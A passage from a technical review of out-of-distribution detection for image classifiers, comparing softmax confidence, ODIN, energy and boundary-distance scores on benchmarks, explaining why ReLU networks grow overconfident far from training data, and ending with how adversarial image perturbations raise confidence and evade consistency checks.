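| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Uniform random noise | 99% | 83% |
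| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Printed letters (notMNIST) | 85% | 92% |
| 15 newsgroup subjects | 5 other newsgroup subjects | 75% | 65% |
| Newspaper text, parts of speech | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newspaper text, parts of speech | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

The digit classifier gave printed letters an average maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 92%. Real digits usually scored even higher, so the AUROC was still 85%. A threshold set on real digits would catch many of the letters, but anyone who read the MSP as the probability that a label is correct would trust nearly all the labels given to letters.

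The weblog result is the weakest but also the least worrying, because the classifier labels words with parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and these labels still apply in weblogs. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that these examples are unusually close to the training data. A high MSP may therefore be justified on a weblog, but not on a letter that the classifier labels as a digit.

### ODIN, the highest logit and energy

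In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) proposed ODIN, which changes the MSP in two ways without retraining the network. It divides the logits by a high temperature, usually 1,000, and slightly alters the image before computing the score.

At such a high temperature, a series expansion gives approximately:

MSP ≈ 1 ÷ (N − S ÷ T), where N is the number of classes, T is the temperature and S is the sum of the gaps between the highest logit and each of the others

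The ranking then depends on how far the top class is ahead of all the other classes combined. For a familiar photograph of a cat, the classifier may score one other class, such as fox, almost as high as cat and still score all the rest far lower.

The second change moves every pixel value by a small fixed amount ε in whichever direction raises the MSP:

new pixel value = old value + ε × sign of the rate at which log MSP changes with that pixel

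For a small ε, log MSP rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of these rates, so it rises most for images where it responds strongly to pixel changes. ODIN relies on this rise being larger for familiar images than for OOD ones, which widens the gap between their scores.

The highest logit and the energy score (the logarithm of the sum of e^(logit) over all classes) need neither change. They restore the overall level of the logits, which softmax removes:

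log MSP = highest logit − energy

The overall level of the logits may be informative. A truck can lack most of the features that count as evidence for any animal, and if it does, a classifier trained on animals will give it low logits for every class. Two invented photographs illustrate this.

| Score | Cat, logits 6, 4, −2 | Truck labelled "cat", logits 2, −1, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.881 | 0.909 |
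| MSP at a temperature of 1,000 | 0.3344 | 0.3340 |
| Highest logit | 6 | 2 |
| Energy | 6.13 | 2.09 |

The MSP ranks the truck above the cat, but the other three scores rank them correctly. Real trucks may not have low logits, so the scores need testing.

Researchers often report FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that a system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on cropped photographs from other classes, Liang, Li and Srikant reduced FPR95 from 34.7% with the MSP to 4.3% with ODIN. With CIFAR-100 and resized photographs of scenes, the reduction was smaller, from 83.3% to 58.0%.

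On one kind of random noise, the CIFAR-100 network's MSP had an AUROC of 30.6%, so noise usually scored higher than real photographs. ODIN raised the AUROC only to 40.5%. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported 88% for noise with a different CIFAR-100 network, so a score's success with one network is weak evidence that it will work with another.

### Distance to the boundaries between classes

*Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2023) introduced fDBD, a score based on an image's distance from the decision boundaries in feature space. The score relies on the observation that images like the training data tend to lie farther from these boundaries than out-of-distribution images do.

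1. For every class other than the predicted one, calculate the image's distance in feature space from the boundary between that class and the predicted one.
2. Average these distances.
3. Divide by the distance from the image's features to the average features of the training data.

The average boundary distance is divided by the distance from the training average because images far from that average also tend to be far from the boundaries, whether or not they are familiar. Suppose a familiar image has an average boundary distance of 4 and lies 8 from the training average, while an OOD image has distances of 5 and 20. The familiar image scores 4/8 = 0.5 and the OOD image scores 5/20 = 0.25, even though the OOD image is farther from the boundaries. If all the boundaries passed through the training average, moving an image twice as far from it in the same direction would also double its boundary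 distance, leaving the score unchanged.

On ImageNet, the average boundary distance alone had AUROCs between 83% and 91% on four out-of-distribution datasets. Distance from the training average was close to chance, at 42% to 59%. Dividing the boundary distance by the distance from the training average gave AUROCs between 84% and 94%.

The score averages the distances to the boundaries with several classes, whereas "distance to the decision boundary" usually means the distance to the nearest one. Liu and Qin found that detection improved as they averaged over more classes. As with ODIN's high temperature, the more distant classes evidently help indicate whether an image resembles the training data.

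With a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, fDBD had an average AUROC of 89.3%, compared with 82.0% for the MSP and 86.2% for energy. On CIFAR-10, calculating fDBD added no measurable time to the 0.53 milliseconds the network needed per image, while a step-by-step search for the boundaries took 992 milliseconds.

These OOD datasets consisted of plants, scenes and textures. The advantage is less consistent when the unknown classes are closer to the known ones. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compared scores on the Swin-T transformer. At the 95% threshold, fDBD accepted 27% of the OOD images from iNaturalist, which are plant photographs, and the MSP accepted 37%. On SSB-hard, a near-OOD set, fDBD accepted 86% and the MSP 81%.

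### Where the MSP stands on large benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested the scores under the same conditions, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives AUROCs and includes ASH, a method that reshapes the network's internal features before scoring them.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
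| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| Highest logit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

On ImageNet, every alternative beats the maximum softmax probability (MSP) by at least four points on far out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, but the best gains about two points on near OOD inputs. ODIN does worse than the MSP on CIFAR-10, where it originally had its most striking result. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues excluded the resized photographs used in ODIN's original tests, since these contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial.

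The ranking also depends on the network. ASH, the best score in the table for ImageNet, did worse than guessing with Swin-T in the *Vendi Novelty Scores* comparison. Its average AUROC was 45%, while the MSP's was 82%. *DAVIS* (Hassan et al., 2026) found that energy beat the MSP by about five points on one convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and lost to it by about seven on another, EfficientNet-b0. The MSP is seldom the best score, but on standard photographs it rarely fails as badly as ASH did with Swin-T.

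In September 2026, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues introduced a much harder test, *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built from mistakes in ImageNet's validation set. For example, ImageNet's labellers had called a Denison barb, a type of fish, an "electric ray". Two annotators independently checked 2,597 doubtful images against descriptions, web searches and similar ImageNet classes, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They kept 655 images that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes.

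These images are difficult because people had mistaken them for known classes. They also come from the same collection as the familiar images, so a detector cannot rely on differences in photographic style. The table gives FPR95 for five of the eight networks tested, with the best of 21 detectors chosen separately for each network.

| Network | MSP | Energy | fDBD | Best of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
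| ResNet50 | 85.8% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 80.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.3% | 74.5% | 78.8% | 69.0% |
| DINOv2-g | 79.1% | 71.1% | 73.6% | 68.7% |
| EVA02-L | 70.5% | 67.2% | 71.6% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2% | 70.8% | 82.1% | 64.4% |

Every detector accepted most of the OOD images. fDBD accepted more of them than the MSP did on seven of the eight networks, although its AUROC was higher on four. The ranking of energy and the MSP also depends on the measure. For EVA02-L, energy accepted fewer OOD images than the MSP at the 95% threshold, but its AUROC was 68.9%, compared with 74.4% for the MSP. An operator should compare scores at the threshold the system will use.

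The same EVA02-L network did far better on other datasets. With the best detector for each, its FPR95 was 1.2% on plants and 16.9% on NINCO, a hand-checked set of unknown classes. OOD detection results are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which OOD dataset was used.

Mistakes in the benchmarks can also make detectors look worse than they are. Some images labelled OOD contain an object from a known class, so a detector that correctly accepts them is scored as wrong. In the comparison by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the lowest FPR95 on a dataset of species photographs was 40.2% for the full set and 15.1% for a sample without such images. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose OOD set included a whole training class. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

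Most of these tests leave out images of known classes that look different from the training images. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected photographs of known classes to the ImageNet images, the AUROC of the MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8% for near OOD and from 85.2% to 72.3% for far OOD. Many of the added photographs had low MSP scores, as images of new classes do. But the network's accuracy on the known classes also fell, from 76% to 54%, so many of those low scores belonged to wrong predictions. Scores that count as OOD detection failures in this test may therefore be useful for finding errors.

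### Better at OOD detection, worse at finding errors

Energy and fDBD both beat the MSP at recognising far OOD images for ImageNet classifiers, but both did worse than the MSP at detecting errors in tests by Kalita and Singh and by Shin and Kim.

An image of a fox that the classifier calls a cat still resembles the training data, which contains many foxes, so a good out-of-distribution detector should accept it. Finding the error requires comparing the image with typical cats. When Shin and Kim's distance score compared an image with correctly classified examples of its predicted class instead of with all classes together, its AUROC for finding errors rose by 5.6 percentage points. Most of this gain disappeared when they combined the distance with the maximum softmax probability, which already reflects how well the classes separate.

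The better choice depends on what the system does with a rejected input. Suppose 1,000 photographs include 50 trucks and 50 animals that the classifier mislabels. A perfect truck detector would reject every truck but accept the 50 mislabeled animals. A score that caught 70% of each group would accept 30 wrong labels in total, though it would probably also reject some correct ones. If the aim is to collect trucks so that someone can add a new class, the truck detector is better.

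### Do these scores answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment to such scores can fix them. Training a classifier to tell cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from a dog. If a dog shares a few features with trucks, the network may classify it as a truck with high confidence. The MSP and other logit scores measure uncertainty about which known label to choose, whereas OOD detection is meant to determine whether the input came from a different source. *Position* (2026) makes a similar objection to predictive uncertainty in general.

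Li and colleagues found two kinds of mistake, as expected if an uncertain label and an unfamiliar input are different problems. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so their labels are uncertain even though the photographs are familiar. Logit scores separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Unfamiliar images of striped textures had scores indistinguishable from those of familiar photographs, and detection was close to chance.

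Scores based on distances between features can also fail to pick out unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and their features overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

One of their examples is less convincing. They trained a language model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. More than 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI, then passed a test based on logit scores. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model could have classified many of those examples correctly, and accepting them is a mistake only if the purpose is to detect a change of source.

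One remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as "anything else" but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training a network to be uncertain about a broad set of outliers improved detection of outliers in most of their tests, but it reduced accuracy on known classes whose appearance had changed by more than 10%.

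A network can contain the information needed to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs even if it was not trained to detect them. Li and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier to separate familiar images from OOD images using the network's features. The classifier's error rate estimates the lowest error that any score based on those features could achieve. For the largest network they tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, this estimated minimum was a little over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of unknown classes. Existing scores did considerably worse, so most of their error came from using the features badly. Li and colleagues also accept that broad pretraining generally helps and that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) remains highly competitive.

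Using the features well requires some idea of what to look for. Li and colleagues found that the directions in feature space that best revealed one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the missing knowledge as words. They used models that compare images with class names, and scored each image by this ratio:

score = similarity to known names ÷ (similarity to known names + similarity to outside names), with similarities summed over each list

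For one such model, the best score based on known names alone had an FPR95 of 71.8% on *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. Adding outside names reduced this to 51.3% when a language model generated 20 close relatives of each known class, and to 6.0% when the names were the true ones of the 522 outside classes. The model could therefore detect nearly all the outside images, but only when given the names of the classes they might belong to. An animal clinic could supply such names by listing the species it might receive, but a self-driving car may meet objects that nobody thought to list.

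Confusing ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones may do little harm in a system that only needs to avoid wrong labels. Such a system can reject both an ambiguous cat and an unknown wolf because their labels are not safe to use, and accept a drawing of a cat that it labels correctly. But this does not help with the striped textures, which the classifier mislabels with as much confidence as it labels familiar photographs.

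## Why confidence can be high far from the training data

Suppose a classifier describes each animal by just two numbers. Its training cats cluster around the point (2, 0), its training dogs cluster around (−2, 0), and the decision boundary is the vertical line halfway between them. If the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by twice the first number, four points get these scores:

| Point | Position | Distance to the boundary | Maximum softmax probability (MSP) |
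|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | Among the training cats | 2 | 0.982 |
| (0, 0) | Halfway between the cats and the dogs | 0 | 0.5 |
| (20, 50) | Far from all training data | 20 | 1 (rounded) |
| (0, 50) | Far from all training data | 0 | 0.5 |

The training data contains nothing like (20, 50), yet both scores are higher there than for a typical cat. Both fail because they measure where an input lies relative to the boundary, not how much training data lies nearby. Requiring both scores to be high would therefore give no extra protection.

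### Ambiguity and lack of knowledge

The points (0, 0) and (0, 50) have identical scores, but their classifications are uncertain for different reasons. An animal at (0, 0) resembles both classes, and more training data might not make it possible to tell which it is. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. The uncertainty at (0, 50) is epistemic, which means that training examples from that area could reduce it. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) illustrates the difference with a classifier of handwritten digits. A digit that could be a 1 or a 7 causes aleatoric uncertainty. A picture of clothing causes epistemic uncertainty because the classifier was trained only on digits.

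Softmax values can be low for an input the classifier recognizes and high for one that belongs to none of its classes. Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024), in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning*, imagine a cat-or-dog classifier that outputs 0.5 for each class when shown a photograph of a cat and a dog together, even though it has clearly detected both animals. Given a cactus, it outputs 0.15 and 0.85, so a threshold of 0.8 would accept the cactus and reject the photograph of the two animals.

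The two kinds of uncertainty also depend on which features describe the inputs. Cats and foxes may overlap in weight. Adding tail length as a second feature may separate them, but the same number of examples then leaves more of the feature space empty. Fakour and colleagues point out that such a change reduces uncertainty from ambiguity but increases uncertainty from lack of knowledge.

### The theorem about ReLU networks

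Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that many neural networks become highly confident far from the training data in almost every direction, as happens at (20, 50). Their theorem covers networks whose units use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions. Inside each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

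The theorem's one condition is that no region gives two classes identical weights. If it holds, then for almost every input x, the MSP of αx (x with all its values multiplied by α) approaches 1 as α grows. The proof follows the ray from the zero input through x.

1. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves a region can never re-enter it. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.
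2. From that point on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. For almost every x, one class has a higher rate than all the others.
3. That class's lead over each rival therefore grows without limit, and its softmax value approaches 1.

This happens in a tiny network with one input, t, and two ReLU units, a = max(0, t) and b = max(0, t − 2). The cat logit is 2a − 3b, the dog logit is a, and the fox logit is always 0. Suppose t is between 1 and 2 for all the training cats.

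| t | Cat, dog and fox logits | Label | Logit margin | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | Cat | 1 | 0.665 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | Cat | 2 | 0.867 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 0 | Tie | 0 | 0.488 |
| 5 | 1, 5, 0 | Dog | 4 | 0.976 |
| 10 | −4, 10, 0 | Dog | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 20 | −14, 20, 0 | Dog | 20 | 0.999999998 |

The ray enters its last region at t = 2. From there, each unit increase in t raises the dog logit by 2 relative to the cat logit and by 1 relative to the fox logit. The distance to the boundary in feature space also grows without limit, because it is the logit difference divided by a fixed number.

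The same network shows why the theorem's condition is necessary. When t is negative, both units output 0, all three classes have the same weights, and the MSP stays at one third however negative t becomes. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine this happening in a normally trained network unless its output is constant.

Temperature scaling only moves the problem farther from the training data. Dividing the logits by 10 lowers the maximum softmax probability (MSP) at t = 20 to 0.856, but at t = 200 the MSP is 0.999999998. Rejecting inputs with a low MSP doesn't help either, because the most distant inputs have the highest MSP.

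Other classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, can avoid high confidence far from the training data. Each logit in such a network is a weighted sum of terms of the form e^(−γ × distance²), with one term for each training example. Far from the data, all the terms are close to zero, so every class gets nearly the same probability. Hein and colleagues also calculated a distance that guarantees this. With three classes, γ = 1 and weights that differ by at most 10 in total between any two classes, any input at least 2.42 from every training example gets probabilities within 0.01 of one third.

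*Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that people often overstate results of this kind, and stresses that the theorem is about ReLU networks. Many current networks, including most transformers, use layer normalisation, which rescales each input's features to a standard size. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) notes that this keeps the logits bounded, so the MSP cannot get arbitrarily close to 1. Batch normalisation does not bound the logits, because it uses statistics from the training data and an unfamiliar input can still be arbitrarily large. Even bounded logits can produce high confidence; for example, a logit margin of 10 over each of two rival classes gives an MSP of 0.9999.

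### When inputs cannot grow forever

Hein and colleagues accept that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. They still tested the effect of scaling by multiplying random noise until a network's MSP reached 99.9%. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then cut the pixel values back to the valid range. Across four datasets, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still had an MSP above 95%.

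So valid images can trigger the problem, but at a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the colour values would be at their maximum. The result would be a mostly white picture with scattered specks, which a camera would seldom produce.

Other kinds of data have no natural limit. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) predict a patient's stage of disease from a brain scan and its date. The scan's values stay within a normal range, but the date keeps increasing. They proved that confidence still approaches 1 when only some of the inputs grow. The fixed inputs add a constant to each unit in the first layer, so the network is equivalent to a smaller ReLU network that receives only the growing inputs.

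Hoffmann and Klein trained on scans from 2005 to 2008 and tested on scans of some of the same people from 2016 onwards. They report that predictions can already be close to the theoretical limit a few years beyond the training data. The theorem therefore matters most for inputs such as time, income or sensor readings, which can drift beyond the values in the training set.

### Remedies

Hoffmann and Klein replaced the single set of final-layer weights with a range of plausible ones and averaged the softmax values over samples from that range. If 60% of the sampled weights make "mild impairment" almost certain and 40% make "Alzheimer's" almost certain, the averaged values give an MSP of about 0.6. The averaging substantially improved long-term predictions and added only one or two seconds per patient, although the later test data had just 103 observations. Rashid and colleagues caution that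 such averaging does not guarantee the ideal confidence far from the data.

Another approach is to train the network to be uncertain about noise. Hein and colleagues did this in two ways. The first used noise images unchanged, and the second searched around each noise image for the version with the highest confidence and trained on that. For a CIFAR-10 network, the second method cut the average MSP on noise from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest possible value with ten classes. When they searched for high-confidence noise again after training, the average was 11.2%, compared with 98.5% for the first method. Accuracy hardly changed.

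But the new training did not help with photographs of unknown objects. The network's average MSP on CIFAR-100 images was 76.4% with or without it. The training also did not remove the problem described by the theorem, since multiplying noise by a median factor of 45 still produced an MSP of 99.9%.

Rashid and colleagues proposed a fix called PreLoad that adds a class for unfamiliar inputs and makes its logit grow faster than the others:

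logit of the extra class = sum over all features of (positive weight × feature²) + constant

Far along a ray, features grow in proportion to α, so ordinary logits grow no faster than α, while the extra class's logit grows with α². In the tiny network above, suppose the extra class has a weight of 0.1 on each unit and a constant of −5. Its logit is 11.4 at t = 10, where the logit for "dog" is 10, and 67.4 at t = 20, where the logit for "dog" is 20. But at t = 5 it is only −1.6, and the network still labels the input "dog" with an MSP of 0.97, so the guarantee applies only far enough along the ray. To catch nearer inputs, Rashid and colleagues also trained the extra class on 300,000 varied images.

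The table gives FPR95, so lower is better. The far-away inputs are noise images moved a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. The "ordinary" figures are averages over six standard OOD sets.

| Method | Digits, far away | Digits, ordinary | CIFAR-10, far away | CIFAR-10, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 99.9% | 10.9% | 99.7% | 51.1% |
| Density of the features | 0% | 47.7% | 0% | 38.0% |
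| Extra class with an ordinary logit | 99.9% | 3.3% | 40.0% | 5.7% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.6% | 0% | 6.0% |

Success far from the training data is a poor guide to success on ordinary OOD images. The standard digit network failed almost completely on far-away noise but did quite well on ordinary OOD images. The density score, which estimates how common an input's features are in the training data, was perfect far away but worse than the standard network on ordinary OOD images for digits. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts how cells respond to changes, uses the same general idea and proves that the density approaches zero far from the data, even with ReLU units.

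The squared features provide the guarantee, but the training images probably account for most of the improvement on ordinary OOD images, since the two extra classes did about equally well on those images.

### Why the MSP often works anyway

On standard tests, the MSP detects unfamiliar photographs much better than chance, which it could not do if the theorem described what usually happens to them. To explain this, Pearce and colleagues argue that two-dimensional pictures like the one at the start of this section are misleading because a network has nothing to extract from an input of only two numbers. The easiest way to make such an input unfamiliar is to make the numbers larger. A photograph of a shoe, however, is unfamiliar to a digit classifier because it lacks most of the features that distinguish digits.

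Deep layers filter for those features. When few of them are present, the final features tend to be weak, and any that are present tend to appear in unusual combinations. Weak features lower the MSP as a higher temperature does: halving all the features halves the logits (ignoring constants), which has the same effect as doubling the temperature.

Unusual combinations lower the MSP reliably only if the classes are well arranged. Each class's weight vector can be pictured as an arrow in feature space. In the best arrangement, according to Pearce and colleagues, the arrows are equally long and every pair is separated by the same angle:

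cosine of the angle between two classes = −1 ÷ (K − 1), where K is the number of classes

When the average features of the classes point as far apart as possible, the angle between any two is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. This arrangement provably minimises a regularised cross-entropy loss when the classes are equally common and their average features are equally long, so ordinary training pushes networks towards it. Real networks come close, although related classes such as dog breeds sit nearer to each other. *BootOOD* (2025) describes this structure by its current name, neural collapse, in which each class's features also cluster tightly around their average.

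With evenly spread arrows, turning an input's features away from the nearest class lowers the MSP. Pearce and colleagues proved this for two, three and very large numbers of classes. If the arrows are unevenly spread, turning the features away can raise the MSP instead. Suppose the three arrows are (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Features of (1, 0) point exactly along the third arrow and get an MSP of 0.67. Turning them 26 degrees, to about (0.9, −0.44), raises the MSP to 0.70 because it also moves them away from the first arrow.

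A simplified formula combines both effects:

MSP ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × e^(−s × (f + 1 ÷ (K − 1))))

Here s is the strength of the features (the length of the feature vector), and f is their familiarity (the cosine of the angle to the nearest class's arrow). For ten classes, with arrows of length 1:

| Strength | Familiarity | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.937 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.904 |
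| 4 | 0.5 | 0.561 |

Halving only one of the two leaves the maximum softmax probability (MSP) above 0.9, but halving both lowers it to 0.561. The formula assumes that all the other classes are equally far from the input, which is only roughly true.

### Testing the explanation

Pearce and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of the classes matters by training several versions of a small network on three classes of handwritten digits. They fixed the final-layer weights in a different pattern in each version, except for one that learned its own. All versions labelled about 99.5% of test digits correctly, but only the version with evenly spread weight vectors and the one that learned its own weights were good at telling digits from clothing. Because the final layer was the main difference between the versions, this is fairly direct evidence that the arrangement affects OOD detection and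 that accuracy does not reveal the difference. The test was small, with three classes and three runs of each version.

One test of the filtering effect used digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels and more than 100 million random patterns of the same size. The patterns with the highest softmax probability for each class were noisy but contained recognisable traces of the digits. In a separate experiment, deeper networks were better at detecting unfamiliar images, even after extra depth had stopped improving their accuracy.

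*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) similarly reports that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. With ten equally common classes, that guess would be 10% for each. This is consistent with the theorem, because inputs can become less like the training data without becoming larger.

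### Extrapolation and overlapping features

The MSP still misses many unfamiliar inputs, and Pearce and colleagues tried to measure the causes. One possible cause is extrapolation, in which an input's features lie beyond those of the training data, as in the theorem. Another is overlap, in which an unfamiliar input produces the same features as a familiar one. For example, their network trained on ankle boots and two other kinds of clothing confidently labelled handwritten digits as ankle boots.

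One experiment separated the effects of extrapolation and overlap by comparing softmax entropy with a score based on feature density. It trained a network on each of five datasets and tested it on the other four. A density score can detect features that lie beyond those of the training data, but not features that overlap with them. The AUROC gained by switching to density therefore counts as the loss from extrapolation, and the remaining gap to 100% counts as the loss from overlap.

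| Training data | AUROC of softmax entropy | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 96.3% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 88.7% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 90.9% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

(The paper prints the overlap figure for CIFAR-10 as 0.7, but the other numbers leave 10.7.)

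On average, overlap did more harm than extrapolation. This was true on the three sets of colour photographs, but extrapolation did more harm on the two simple greyscale datasets. The overlap figures may be too high, because the method attributes any error in the density estimate to overlap.

The extrapolation column also includes losses from ambiguity. If many training images are ambiguous, they rightly get a low MSP, so a low MSP no longer sets unfamiliar images apart. Mukhoti and colleagues mixed deliberately ambiguous digits into the training data, and the softmax score then had an AUROC of 84% for detecting clothing, compared with about 94% in Pearce and colleagues' test with ordinary digits. Pearce and colleagues discuss this experiment and limit their conclusions to datasets with little ambiguity and OOD images from unrelated sources.

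Pretraining almost eliminated both causes. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet separately on satellite images, tissue slides, pets, flowers and bean leaves. Softmax entropy had an average AUROC of 99.5%, and the density score was close to perfect. These subjects look very different from one another, so both measures could do worse on subjects that look more alike.

### Larger pretrained models

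More recent work supports the idea that the arrangement of classes matters. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, took eight measurements of neural collapse in convolutional networks and fine-tuned vision transformers. Networks with similar measurements tended to have similar rankings of OOD scores, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. Scores based on decision boundaries did better when the features were more collapsed and better aligned with the class weights. The measurements could also help choose a score for a new network without OOD data. However, the study only compares scores, so it does not directly test why the MSP works.

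More collapse may not always be better. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite Harun and colleagues' finding that stronger collapse improved OOD detection but made networks worse at handling shifted data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites Haas and colleagues for the opposite result on detection, and finds that training on a single narrow domain causes especially severe collapse. The two detection results could both be right, because evenly spread classes leave more room for unfamiliar inputs to get a low MSP, but a network that keeps only what separates its known classes may discard the details that would reveal an unfamiliar class.

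Transformers seem to keep more of those details. *CORE* (2026) examined what remains of an image's features after removing the part that reflects the classifier's confidence. For familiar images, this remainder tended to point in a direction typical of the predicted class. The difference in alignment between familiar and OOD images was 0.267 and 0.325 for two transformers, and 0.048 to 0.086 for convolutional networks. This fits Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's finding that scores using such remainders were among the best for OOD detection on fine-tuned transformers.

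## Scores on inputs and models altered to mislead

An attacker can deliberately cause the kind of confident errors that classifiers also make by accident. An adversarial attack changes an input slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. The attacker can usually raise the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as well, because the label and the MSP depend on the same logits.

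In an invented example, an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog". The attacker must change the image until the dog logit exceeds the cat logit. Changing it further in the same direction widens the gap between the two logits.

| Stage | Cat, dog and fox logits | Label | Logit margin | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 1, 0 | Cat | 2 | 0.844 |
| Just past the boundary | 1.9, 2.1, 0 | Dog | 0.2 | 0.515 |
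| Further | 1, 3, 0 | Dog | 2 | 0.844 |
| Further still | −1, 5, 0 | Dog | 5 | 0.991 |

A threshold on either the MSP or the logit margin would catch the attack that stops just past the boundary. In the last row, both scores are higher for the wrong label than they were for the right label before the attack. How far past the boundary an attacker can move the input depends on the largest change allowed (the budget) and on how strongly the logits respond to that change.

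### Attacked images that outscore clean ones

Kalita and Singh attacked 14 publicly available CIFAR-10 networks in 2026. The smallest attacks could change each colour value by up to 2/255, less than 1% of its range. The table shows how well different scores separated clean images from attacked ones. AUROC here is the chance that a random clean image scores higher than a random attacked one.

| Score | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
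|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.0% | 10.5% | 2.3% |
| Energy | 36.6% | 10.6% | 2.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 72.3% | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| Consistency score | 82.9% | 80.0% | 72.6% |
| Stability of the features | 91.4% | 93.6% | 88.8% |

An AUROC below 50% means the attacked image usually scores higher than the clean one. The attacked image had the higher MSP in about 63% of pairs at the smallest budget and about 98% at the largest. A system that rejects low scores would therefore reject clean images more readily than attacked ones.

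A user could reverse the rule and reject the images with the highest MSPs. At the largest budget, this would give an AUROC of 97.7%, higher than that of any other score in the table. But it would also reject the clean predictions that are most likely to be right, and an attacker could avoid it by stopping the attack at an ordinary MSP.

The consistency score, based on stability under six mild alterations, was worse than the MSP at finding errors on clean images. On attacked images it beat both the MSP and the logit margin in all 42 runs at every budget, as Kalita and Singh had predicted. They suggest that smoothing an image partly undoes the attack. A consistency score based on noise alone, which does not smooth the image, had an AUROC of 58.3% at the smallest budget and 6.1% at the largest.

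The full consistency score also weakened as the budget grew, probably because stronger attacks push images so far past the boundary that mild alterations no longer bring them back. At every budget, the score performed worse than a measure of how far the network's internal features moved under the same alterations.

### When the attacker knows about the check

These attacks were not designed to pass the consistency check. Kalita and Singh also tested four of the networks against attacks designed to keep the new label stable under the six alterations. The table gives the results at a budget of 8/255.

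| Attacker's emphasis on stability | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% |
| Moderate | 86% | 67% |
| Heavy | 9% | 5% |

When the attack heavily emphasized stability, attacked images were more stable than clean ones, so the check failed completely as a detector. This did little harm because 91% of the attacks failed to change the label. Kalita and Singh conclude that their attacker could fool the network or keep the label stable, but rarely both.

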